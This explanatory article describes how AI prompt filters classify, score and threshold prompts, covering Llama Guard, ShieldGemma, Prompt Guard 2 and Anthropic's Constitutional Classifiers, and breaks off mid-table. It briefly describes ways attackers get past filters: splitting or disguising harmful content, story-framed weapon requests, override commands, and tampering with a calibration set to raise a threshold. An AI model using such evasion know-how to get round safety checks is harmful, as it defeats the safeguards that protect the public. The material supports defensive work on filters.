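# Block-or-allow filtering of AI prompts: how it works and where it fails

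## What a block-or-allow prompt filter is

A prompt filter is a component of an AI service, separate from the main language model, that checks a user's prompt to determine whether the model may answer it. The simplest filters either allow the prompt, and the model answers as usual, or block it, and the user receives a fixed message or an error instead. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini and Claude, use prompt filters to keep those models from assisting with weapons development, cyberattacks and other serious harm. Most of these filters are classifiers, which are models trained to assign inputs to categories, here "safe" or "unsafe". A classifier usually gives each prompt a numerical score, and the filter blocks any prompt whose score reaches a set threshold.

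### The path of a prompt

Suppose one user asks a chatbot why bread dough needs salt, and another asks for help producing a nerve agent. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how such prompts are handled on Bedrock, the service through which AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers language models to other companies. The filter checks each prompt against every policy the customer company has switched on, such as one on violence or one on attempts to trick the model, and runs the checks in parallel to save time. The bread question passes, so the model writes an answer. The filter then checks the answer, and the user reads it exactly as the model wrote it, with no sign that anything was checked.

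When the nerve-agent request fails a check, Bedrock discards the model's run and returns a message that the company wrote in advance. The company pays for the check but not for the model's run.

What the second user sees depends on the provider. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a blocked prompt produces an HTTP 400 error, the web's code for a bad request, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, and the application's developer has to turn it into a readable message. The interface to Google's Gemini models returns the same code, according to Google's *Safety settings*, and some of its messages begin with "Input blocked:". Users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, get an error message when a filter on the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model blocks them. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* advises them to rephrase, switch to another model or send feedback. On the newer Claude Fable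 5, they usually see a notice that a less capable model has taken over, or a paused conversation if they have turned off automatic switching, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of such safeguards, give a formal definition. In slightly simplified notation, the filter is a function, Assess, that takes a prompt P and returns either "allow" or "block". On "block", a safe stock reply replaces the model's response R. On "allow", R goes to the user. An attempt to get harmful help through the system therefore succeeds only if two conditions hold together:

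Assess(P) = allow, and Judge(R, G) = True

Judge tests whether the response R meets the harmful goal G. The first condition concerns the filter, and the second concerns the model.

### Blocks, refusals and other safeguards

A refusal is the main model's own decision not to help, which developers train it to make when a request is harmful. The model processes the prompt and declines in its own words. A block comes from the filter, and the main model plays no part in it. The user may be unable to tell which has happened. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) distinguishes classifier blocks from the model's refusals, but both reach the developer under the label "refusal". An accompanying category such as "cyber" or "bio" identifies the classifier responsible.

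A filter that is separate from the model can block messages the model would answer. Skill Struck, a company that supplies a chat tool to classrooms, sends each pupil's message through OpenAI's moderation service before it reaches Claude. Messages about horror, death or monsters can fail that check, but the same messages pass when a teacher types them directly into Claude, according to Skill Struck's *FAQ*.

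Some filters check the model's output instead, which matters because a harmless question can receive a harmful answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. Microsoft returns an error for a blocked prompt, but for filtered output it returns an otherwise normal response that carries a marker and may break off partway. Other designs check both the prompt and the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that first assesses the prompt alone, then keeps checking the response in light of the prompt while the model is writing it.

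A keyword list is cruder than a classifier. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes word filters that block exact matches to words or phrases the customer chooses, such as profanities or competitors' names. A list containing "kill" would block a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process but allow a threat that avoids the word. A classifier can in principle tell the two apart because its score depends on the whole text, though it can also get either one wrong.

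Account suspension acts on the user, not the prompt. Anthropic bans accounts for reasons that include repeated violations of its usage policy and registration from an unsupported location. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Those totals cover bans for any reason, so they do not measure how many people sent harmful prompts. Anthropic may also temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*.

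### Why add a filter to a model that already refuses

A provider could rely on the model's training rather than a filter, as Google does for many uses. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing "the model's inherent safety". But developers cannot turn off its built-in protections against some harms, such as content that endangers children.

One reason to add a filter is that the provider can change it without retraining the model. Retraining a large model to refuse one more kind of request takes time and may alter its behaviour elsewhere. AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters, and customers receive the new versions automatically. Anthropic reports updating the biology classifier for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on August 6, 2026, first on its own platforms, with the other cloud services to follow.

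Engineers can also test a filter alone. AWS lets customers run one without calling a language model. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also describes a "detect mode", in which the filter records what it finds and takes no action. Inan and colleagues measured their filter against public collections of labelled text, including a set of 1,680 prompts from OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues ran their latest system silently on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of the traffic. That figure includes both justified and unjustified flags, so the system would have wrongly blocked at most 0.05%. It doesn't measure how much harm the system missed.

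The reason providers stress most for using a filter is that it gives them a second chance to catch harm. When Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters from 2025, attempts to get around the safeguards succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the filters in place. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have defeated the model's training. This is the company's own measurement. The system also checked outputs, so it is unknown how much the prompt filter contributed. The rate also doesn't apply to every attacker, because people who know that a filter exists can write prompts designed to get past both the filter and the model's training. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack a system of that generation, and the testers found 13 serious ways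 through it in 695,000 queries.

Because the filter is a separate component, it can also fail while the model keeps working. If Azure's filtering system is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request complete without it and adds an error note to the response. Of the two safeguards, only the model's own training then applies to that request.

### The four possible results

A prompt is harmful or harmless, and the filter blocks it or allows it, which gives four combinations.

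| | Filter blocks | Filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt** | Correct block | Miss (false negative) |
| **Harmless prompt** | Wrong block (false positive) | Correct pass |

The filter correctly blocked the nerve-agent request above and correctly allowed the bread question. A developer reported a likely wrong block on Microsoft's support forum in June 2026 (dw-eastwind, 2026, *Azure OpenAI API*). The developer was building a system to prepare price quotations for industrial safety equipment, and a routine product search returned the content-filter error. This is one customer's account, but it shows how a wrong block can stop an ordinary task without explaining which words were at fault.

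If a filter misses a harmful prompt, the model may still refuse it, so a miss does not always lead to harm. No later stage can correct the error when a filter blocks a harmless prompt, because the model's answer never reaches the user. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters make both errors.

Using the table also requires knowing which row a prompt belongs in. That is easy for prompts about bread or nerve agents, but much harder for dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. An example is a question about how a particular toxin acts on the body.

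### Sessions and memory

A session is the set of messages that one user and the system exchange in one conversation. The main model normally receives the earlier messages along with the new one, so it can interpret a follow-up such as "and what about the second option?" A filter may receive far less. A filter's memory is any information from earlier messages or sessions that affects its current verdict. A stateless filter has no memory, so it treats a given prompt the same way whether the prompt opens the conversation or comes after fifty others.

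Block-or-allow filters can be stateless or have memory, depending on their design, and both kinds are in use. *Prompt Guard 2* documents a small classifier from Meta that labels a single piece of prompt text benign or malicious. AWS lets developers check only the user's input and leave out the conversation history. Llama Guard accepts a conversation of several turns. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored notes about the user, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

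### From moderation services to the filters of 2026

Prompt filters grew out of tools for moderating what people post online, which were a natural first choice when chatbots needed guarding. One such tool, Perspective API, scores text for toxicity. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes a classifier built at OpenAI to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI offered this kind of moderation to developers as a service.

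In December 2023 Inan and colleagues, a team at Meta, argued that these tools were poorly suited to the new job. None of them treated checking the user's prompts and checking the assistant's responses as separate tasks, although users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it. Each tool enforced a fixed policy and ran on a small model, which developers could use only through the provider's interface and could not retrain. To address these problems, the team built Llama Guard by further training Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on part of a collection of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Llama Guard receives the conversation and a policy written as instructions, and it outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. A developer can therefore change the policy by rewriting the instructions. Meta also published the model's weights,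 so others could run and adapt it.

Anthropic followed with Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. The company generated their training examples from a written list of what is and is not allowed, and aimed them at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version blocked 0.38% of production traffic and required about 23% more computation, which limited its practical use. Cunningham and colleagues tried to reduce both numbers with the system they published in January 2026, which flagged 0.05% of traffic.

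By the autumn of 2026, such classifiers were standard on Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models that have them, from the small Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1, and names categories well beyond weapons. One category covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, so a block by a "safety classifier" does not always concern danger to the public.

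One criticism of block-or-allow filters is that they disrupt high-stakes work in fields such as medicine and cyber defence when they wrongly block prompts. The other is that a filter that doesn't retain earlier messages cannot assess a whole session.

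## How a classifier turns a prompt into a verdict

A developer builds a classifier by writing a policy, collecting labelled examples and training a model on them. The classifier scores each new prompt, and the filter compares the score with its threshold.

### From a written policy to a trained classifier

The policy defines what "unsafe" means. *ShieldGemma* (2024), a Google paper on a family of filters with the same name, lists six types of harm, such as harassment and dangerous content, and includes exceptions in their definitions. For example, the rule on sexual content permits medical terms and sex education.

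Policies differ enough that one classifier can label a prompt unsafe while another labels it safe. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the company's small classifier Prompt Guard 2 labels a prompt malicious if it tries to override the model's instructions, whether or not the content is harmful. A plain request for help with a nerve agent contains no such attempt, so the classifier labels it benign. A company that wants to block such requests needs another filter.

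The developer then needs labeled examples. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from conversations collected by Anthropic, generated responses with one of Meta's own models, and asked in-house specialists to label both. Of the prompts, 7,228 were safe and 3,915 fell under criminal planning, but only 166 concerned guns and illegal weapons and 89 concerned suicide and self-harm. The team also reserved a quarter of the data for evaluation. In the categories with the fewest examples, the classifier must therefore rely heavily on what its underlying language model had already learned.

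Google used a language model to generate most of the examples for its ShieldGemma classifier. It started with about 134,000 and selected 15,000, mostly ones that were hard for an earlier model to classify. Three people labelled each example, and the majority vote set the label. A 2–1 vote produces the same label as a 3–0 vote, so the classifier learns from contested examples as if everyone had agreed.

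During training, the classifier computes a score p between 0 and 1 for each example, where 1 means unsafe. A formula called binary cross-entropy then measures how far the score is from the label:

loss = −log(p) if the label is "unsafe"

loss = −log(1 − p) if the label is "safe"

An unsafe example scored 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one scored 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss across all examples.

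Developers can change the formula to discourage particular errors. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta added a penalty meant to reduce false positives on text unlike the training data. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts, the new classifier detected 97.5% of the attacks in Meta's private test, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. Meta attributes the improvement to the new formula, but it also expanded the training data, so the two effects are hard to separate.

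### A worked example

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which household cleaners they should never mix, and a ShieldGemma filter checks the prompt. The filter is a language model that receives the prompt, the policy on dangerous content and an instruction to determine whether the prompt violates that policy. Like any language model, it assigns a likelihood to every word that could come next, but the filter uses only the likelihoods of "Yes" and "No".

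The model outputs these likelihoods as logarithms. Suppose they are −0.33 for "Yes" and −1.71 for "No" (the numbers are invented, but the method is ShieldGemma's). Reversing the logarithms gives 0.72 and 0.18. Other words share the remaining 0.10, which the method ignores. The score is the share that belongs to "Yes":

0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80

The filter blocks the parent's question at a threshold of 0.5 but allows it at 0.9, even though the prompt, the policy and the model's output are the same. Providers choose the threshold by weighing the harmful prompts it would miss against the harmless ones it would block, as the next section explains.

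ShieldGemma repeats the calculation for each type of harm and can take the highest result as the overall score. If the parent's question scores 0.80 for dangerous content and 0.02 for harassment, the overall score is 0.80.

The full formula has two more settings, T and α:

score = [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α] / [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α]

Here LL is the logarithm of a word's likelihood. The calculation above uses T = 1 and α = 0, the values in the *ShieldGemma* experiments. Raising either setting moves the score closer to 0.5. With T = 2, the parent's question scores 0.67, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would now allow it. Because the score depends on these settings, a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of similar prompts are harmful. Measuring that share requires a test on labelled prompts.

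The same result comes from subtracting the "No" logarithm from the "Yes" logarithm, which gives 1.38, and applying the sigmoid function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The number z is called a logit. A positive logit gives a score above 0.5, and a negative logit gives a score below 0.5. Logits are useful when a filter combines the results of two classifiers, as Anthropic's does.

### Four designs

The smallest design is a text encoder with two classes. The encoder converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. A final layer turns the embedding into one raw number for each class, and the difference between these two numbers is the logit. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which works this way, gives a score of 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a command to ignore previous instructions.

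Encoders are fast because they are small. Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, while Llama Guard has 7 billion. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prompt Guard 2 takes 92 milliseconds to check a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and that a version with 22 million parameters takes 19 milliseconds. The classifier can check at most 512 tokens at a time, so developers have to split longer prompts and check each part separately. Meta uses the LlamaFirewall system, which includes Prompt Guard 2, in its own products.

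Prompt Guard 2's accuracy varies widely between tests. *Prompt Guard 2*, documentation for a Mozilla.ai software library, reports that the classifier detected 97% of the attacks in one collection but had an F1 score of only 0.24 on another. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the best result. Meta designed the classifier for explicit, known attack patterns, so the low score could be because the attacks in the second collection were less obvious.

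An earlier filter splits the same design into two steps. Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, trained an encoder to place the embeddings of safe and unsafe prompts far apart, then trained a simpler model to sort them. The whole filter had about 67 million parameters. Its best version classified 88.8% of 1,037 test prompts correctly and matched the F1 score of WildGuard, a filter about 100 times its size.

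In the second design, a language model such as Llama Guard writes the verdict as text. The score is the probability of the verdict's first word, "safe" or "unsafe".

Because Llama Guard takes its policy as input along with the conversation, Inan and colleagues had to train it to follow whichever policy it was given. They took some unsafe examples, deleted the violated categories from the policy and changed the label to "safe". The training data therefore included the same text with opposite labels, and only the policy determined which label was correct.

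ShieldGemma compares "Yes" and "No" in a similar way, but for one type of harm at a time, so each type gets its own score. A developer can then set a strict threshold for dangerous content and a looser one for profanity. Google released the filter in three sizes, from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. On the set of 1,680 prompts from OpenAI, the largest model had an F1 score of 0.81, no better than the smallest, so a developer may gain little from using it.

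The fourth design, a linear probe, uses numbers that the main model computes anyway. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of intermediate values called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies the sigmoid function:

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training sets W and b. For example, if the activations are 0.9 and −0.4, the weights are 2 and 1, and the constant is −0.4, the logit is (2 × 0.9) + (1 × −0.4) − 0.4 = 1.0 and the score is 0.73. A real probe has far more weights, and one that covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would have about 188,000.

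This probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. However, the main model has to start processing the prompt before the probe can score it, and the developer needs access to the model's internals. Wang and colleagues describe other filters that use these internals, including some that compare a prompt's activations with those of known attacks.

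A probe must also score unfinished text, and one odd word can make its score jump. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logit over 16 consecutive tokens in training. They also give more weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless even if the exchange later becomes harmful.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human testers, their probe resisted attacks almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small language model. The testers hadn't designed their attacks to beat the probe, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block prompts on its own.

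### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how these steps fit together in a large system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, whose "constitution" is a written policy with a harmful and a harmless list. In the edition for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list includes the chemistry of baking, purifying natural gas, scaling up agriculture and developing "release systems" for a computer program. The last three share words with the harmful list, which should make the classifier less likely to treat a word such as "purification" as proof of danger.

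A language model without safety training used the constitution to write prompts, along with harmful and harmless responses to them. The team then translated and rephrased the examples, added known attack techniques, and included harmless queries collected by contractors. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can rewrite the constitution and generate new examples without collecting real conversations about weapons.

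The system has an input classifier for the prompt and an output classifier for the response. The output classifier computes a new score after every token, and the system stops the response if the score passes the threshold. Anthropic built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to protect the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The 0.38% figure for this version is the percentage-point rise in the refusal rate in a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That is only about 19 additional refusals, so the estimate is rough. It also applies only to the chemical-weapons rules. When the team used the same method with rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the reported false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

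The input classifier accounted for most of the estimated 23.7% increase in computation. In the sample used for the estimate, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and responses about 600, so the input classifier had roughly 32 times as much text to process.

Human testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, an attack that reliably gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for practical use. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points come from different systems, so they don't show that one system achieved both results. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bounty programme for the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

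In a sample of the testers' attacks on the prototype, about 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% after the team added the input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Most of the improvement came from checking the prompt. But the filter stopped attacks partly because it was strict enough to block many harmless prompts too, so a more practical threshold would probably have let more attacks through.

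### Screening in two stages

By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had found that attackers could exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers by dividing or disguising harmful content. Replacing the pair with a single exchange classifier made this harder but took about 50% more computation. The team reduced the computation with two-stage screening, in which a lightweight classifier checks all traffic and a more computationally intensive one checks only what the first flags.

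A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't disturb the user, so the first classifier can be sensitive. A miss there is more serious, because the second classifier never checks that prompt.

The team first tried two separate language models, one about a third the size of the other. The smaller model processed all traffic, and about 10% of it reached the larger one. The smaller model therefore accounted for 77% of the cost, and replacing it with a linear probe removed most of that cost.

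In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe's logit is 1.0, which leans towards harmful, and the classifier's is −3.0, which leans strongly towards harmless. The result is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80, or a score of 0.31. If the classifier's logit were 3.0 instead, the result would be 1.90 and the score 0.87. A threshold of 0.5 would allow the first exchange and block the second. The real threshold may be different.

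The system combines the probe with the second classifier instead of letting the classifier decide alone, because the two tend to make different errors. Their scores on recorded attacks were less correlated than those of two separate language-model classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than using either alone.

The silent run that produced the 0.05% figure lasted from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. At these rates, the probe escalates about 5,500 of every 100,000 queries and the system refuses about 50, so more than 99% of escalated queries pass.

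The paper defines the 0.05% as the proportion of all queries refused, although Anthropic describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". It is therefore not a false-positive rate, which would require queries labelled as harmful or harmless.

Anthropic also calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop, which overstates the effect of the new design. The two figures come from different policies, models and samples. Cunningham and colleagues offer a better comparison because they rebuilt the older design and tested it alongside the newer ones.

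| Design | Added computation (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

By this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Even these figures are only roughly comparable, because the designs protected different Claude models. The saving in computation is much larger and clearer. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% more computation when applied to Claude Opus 4.

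Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The vulnerability rate in the table is therefore based on that one discovery, and a second would have doubled it.

### What a two-way verdict loses

With a threshold of 0.5, a filter treats a score of 0.51 the same as 0.99, and 0.49 the same as 0.01. The parent whose question about household cleaners scored 0.80 gets the same message as someone whose prompt scored 0.999.

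Researchers remove some of this uncertainty before training. Zheng and colleagues used a dataset from Nvidia in which annotators could mark a prompt "Needs Caution" if it might be safe or unsafe. They removed all such prompts, so their filter's accuracy of 88.8% excludes the prompts marked as ambiguous, where errors are most likely. Nvidia kept these prompts and trained two versions of Llama Guard, one that treated them as safe and another that treated them as unsafe, so neither version was trained with "Needs Caution" as a separate label.

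Other filters produce a score but don't pass it on. *ShieldGemma* criticises filters that return only a verdict, because developers cannot then set thresholds to suit their own use. Mozilla.ai's library returns the score and the probability of each class along with the verdict, but an application that checks only the verdict still discards this information.

A filter can also discard information about the kind of risk. Llama Guard lists the categories violated, and the best version of Zheng and colleagues' filter also distinguished between categories, but the Zheng design sends every blocked user a generic reply. This matters most when different risks call for different responses. Under Llama Guard's policy, a reply to someone who expresses an intent to harm themselves should link to health resources, which a generic block message doesn't do.

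Adding categories does not always improve a classifier. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for "injection", meaning instructions hidden in outside text, but Meta dropped it because it was too broad to be useful. An unreliable category could also send a user to the wrong kind of help.

The reason for a block is harder to recover than the score or category because these classifiers don't have to produce a reason. ShieldGemma's instructions call for step-by-step reasoning after "Yes" or "No", but the score depends only on the first word, so an explanation written afterwards can't influence it. A linear probe adds up thousands of weighted activations, none of which corresponds to a sentence in the policy. Even if the parent saw "dangerous content, 0.80", they wouldn't know which part of the question to change.

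## How the threshold trades missed harm against blocked users

The same threshold applies to the parent's question about household cleaners and to every other prompt, including the harmful ones. The table ranks eight prompts by invented scores. Half of the prompts are harmful, a far larger share than a real service is likely to receive.

| Prompt | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A request for help producing a nerve agent | Yes | 0.98 |
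| A request for a program that locks a company's files for ransom | Yes | 0.85 |
| A parent's question about which household cleaners never to mix | No | 0.80 |
| A nursing student's question about how nerve agents affect the body | No | 0.60 |
| A request for a weapon recipe, disguised as part of a story | Yes | 0.40 |
| A programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process | No | 0.15 |
| A stalker's request for someone's home address, with no motive given | Yes | 0.10 |
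| A question about why bread dough needs salt | No | 0.01 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the filter blocks only the first request, so it misses three of the four harmful prompts but blocks no harmless ones. At 0.7 it also catches the ransom program prompt, but it blocks the parent's prompt. At 0.3 it catches three harmful prompts and blocks two harmless ones. The provider has to lower the threshold to 0.10 to catch the stalker's prompt as well, and then only the bread question gets through.

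Lowering the threshold never unblocks a prompt, so neither the true-positive rate nor the false-positive rate can fall. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with the example of calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also Rudolph the reindeer.

A better classifier can improve both rates because it changes the order of the prompts. Suppose a new one scores the disguised weapon request at 0.90 and the parent's question at 0.30. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter now catches three harmful prompts instead of two and blocks no harmless ones. Researchers often measure how well a classifier ranks prompts with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In this example, it rises from 0.69 to 0.81. AUROC doesn't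 depend on the threshold, so a provider can't use it alone to work out how many people a particular setting will block.

Anthropic's tests show the same effect in real systems. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their older design and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Testers found serious vulnerabilities less often in the exchange classifier, and a stricter threshold doesn't explain the difference. In the earlier Constitutional Classifiers study, Sharma and colleagues held resistance to attacks constant and found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions.

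A classifier may be good at telling one kind of harm from harmless content but poor at doing so for another. In tests reported in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of harmless cases. On instructions planted to hijack AI agents, it caught only 54% while wrongly blocking 10% of harmless cases. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the planted instructions but would also block more harmless cases.

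*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two methods to choose a threshold. One maximises the Youden index, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For the table above, that gives a threshold of 0.85, which catches two harmful prompts and blocks no harmless ones. The other method, called "pessimistic", uses the lowest score of any known harmful example, here 0.10. This catches every known harmful example, but a single unusual one can lower the threshold for everyone. Neither method accounts for how serious each type of error is.

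### The cost rule

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive a threshold from those costs. Suppose that p is the probability that a prompt is harmful, C_block is the cost of blocking a harmless prompt, C_miss is the cost of allowing a harmful one, and correct decisions cost nothing. A block is a mistake only if the prompt is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C_block. The expected cost of allowing the prompt is p · C_miss. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

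(1 − p) · C_block < p · C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If it is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Only the ratio matters, and the harm doesn't have to be measured in money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as alternatives.

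At a threshold of 0.1%, the filter blocks some prompts that are almost certainly harmless, and it is right to do so given how much worse it is here to miss a harmful prompt than to block a harmless one. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where a bank can rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate because it would lose the whole amount if the payment were fraudulent.

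A wrong block harms some users more than others. Suppose a curious person and a doctor treating a poisoned patient both ask how a particular toxin acts on the body, and a wrong block does 1 unit of harm to the curious person and 100 to the doctor. If allowing a harmful prompt does 1,000 units of harm in either case, the right threshold for blocking is a 0.1% probability that the prompt is harmful for the curious person and 9.1% for the doctor.

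Suppose that each prompt has a 2% chance of being harmful. For the doctor, blocking has an expected loss of 98 units and allowing has an expected loss of 20, so the filter should allow the prompt. For the curious user, blocking has an expected loss of about 1 unit and allowing still has one of 20, so the filter should block the prompt. Because both prompts are equally likely to be harmful, a single threshold can't allow one and block the other.

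A provider that can't tell its users apart can still minimise the total harm from missed prompts and wrong blocks by basing the threshold on the average harm of a wrong block. That may be the best single threshold, but most users lose little when wrongly blocked, so the average understates the harm to a doctor, who loses more. Setting thresholds by user would help only if the provider could verify who is a doctor, since an attacker can claim to be one.

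The expected harm from a miss also depends on the main model. If the model refuses nine out of ten harmful prompts that the filter misses, the expected harm from a miss is a tenth of what it would be if the model answered them all, so the threshold should be higher.

### When a score is not a probability

The threshold rule works only if the classifier's score, p, is calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed frequency of harm. An overconfident classifier might give a score of 0.01% to a group of prompts of which 1% are harmful. A provider using the 0.1% threshold would then allow the whole group, although it should block it because the actual rate of harm is above the threshold.

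In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine language models used as filters, six of them on prompts. They grouped each model's verdicts by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were correct. If a model is 95% confident in 100 verdicts and gets 80 right, the gap is 15 percentage points. The average gap on prompts ranged from 14.4 points for WildGuard to 28.5 for the first Llama Guard. Both models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

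A filter can be accurate but poorly calibrated. On prompts containing known attacks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration gap of 34.9 points. A provider could use its verdicts with some confidence and still be misled by treating its scores as probabilities.

The training data can also distort the scores. Nearly half of the prompts used to train Llama Guard were unsafe. Suppose a classifier trained on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts gives a prompt a score of 0.99, which is the correct probability of harm for that mix. Elkan shows how to adjust this probability for a different base rate, provided the harmful and harmless prompts each resemble those in training. On a service where one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the odds shrink by a factor of 9,999, from 99 to 1 in favour of harm to about 101 to 1 against, so the probability of harm is about 1%.

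One fix is temperature scaling, which adjusts T in the ShieldGemma formula until confidence better matches accuracy. Liu and colleagues found it more useful for checking responses. For prompts, contextual calibration worked better, which corrects a model's general lean towards one answer. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, so it can't make a classifier better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

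A provider can also choose a threshold without using probabilities. Ling and Sheng describe a method that tries different thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest total penalty for errors. The method needs only scores that rank prompts well and examples that reflect real traffic. It gives the usual threshold of 0.5 no special advantage. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, reports that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had their best F1 scores at thresholds of around 0.1.

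Whichever method the provider uses, the threshold can become outdated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied linear probes, which use the main model's internal activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the main model with an updated version and left the probe unchanged. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC hardly changed in any comparison, so a provider that monitored only AUROC would have missed these changes.

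Shire and Kim restored the false-positive rate by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and choosing a new threshold. This needs no new labels, but an attacker could tamper with the stored set. When the researchers replaced 1% of the set with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, those prompts filled the top 1% of scores and raised the threshold above the scores of almost all harmful prompts. The filter then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

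### Why most blocks can be wrong

If harmful prompts are rare, even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of the prompts it blocks. Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has a true-positive rate of 95%. The filter catches 95 harmful prompts and misses 5. How many harmless prompts it blocks depends on its false-positive rate, which applies to the other 999,900.

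| False-positive rate | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
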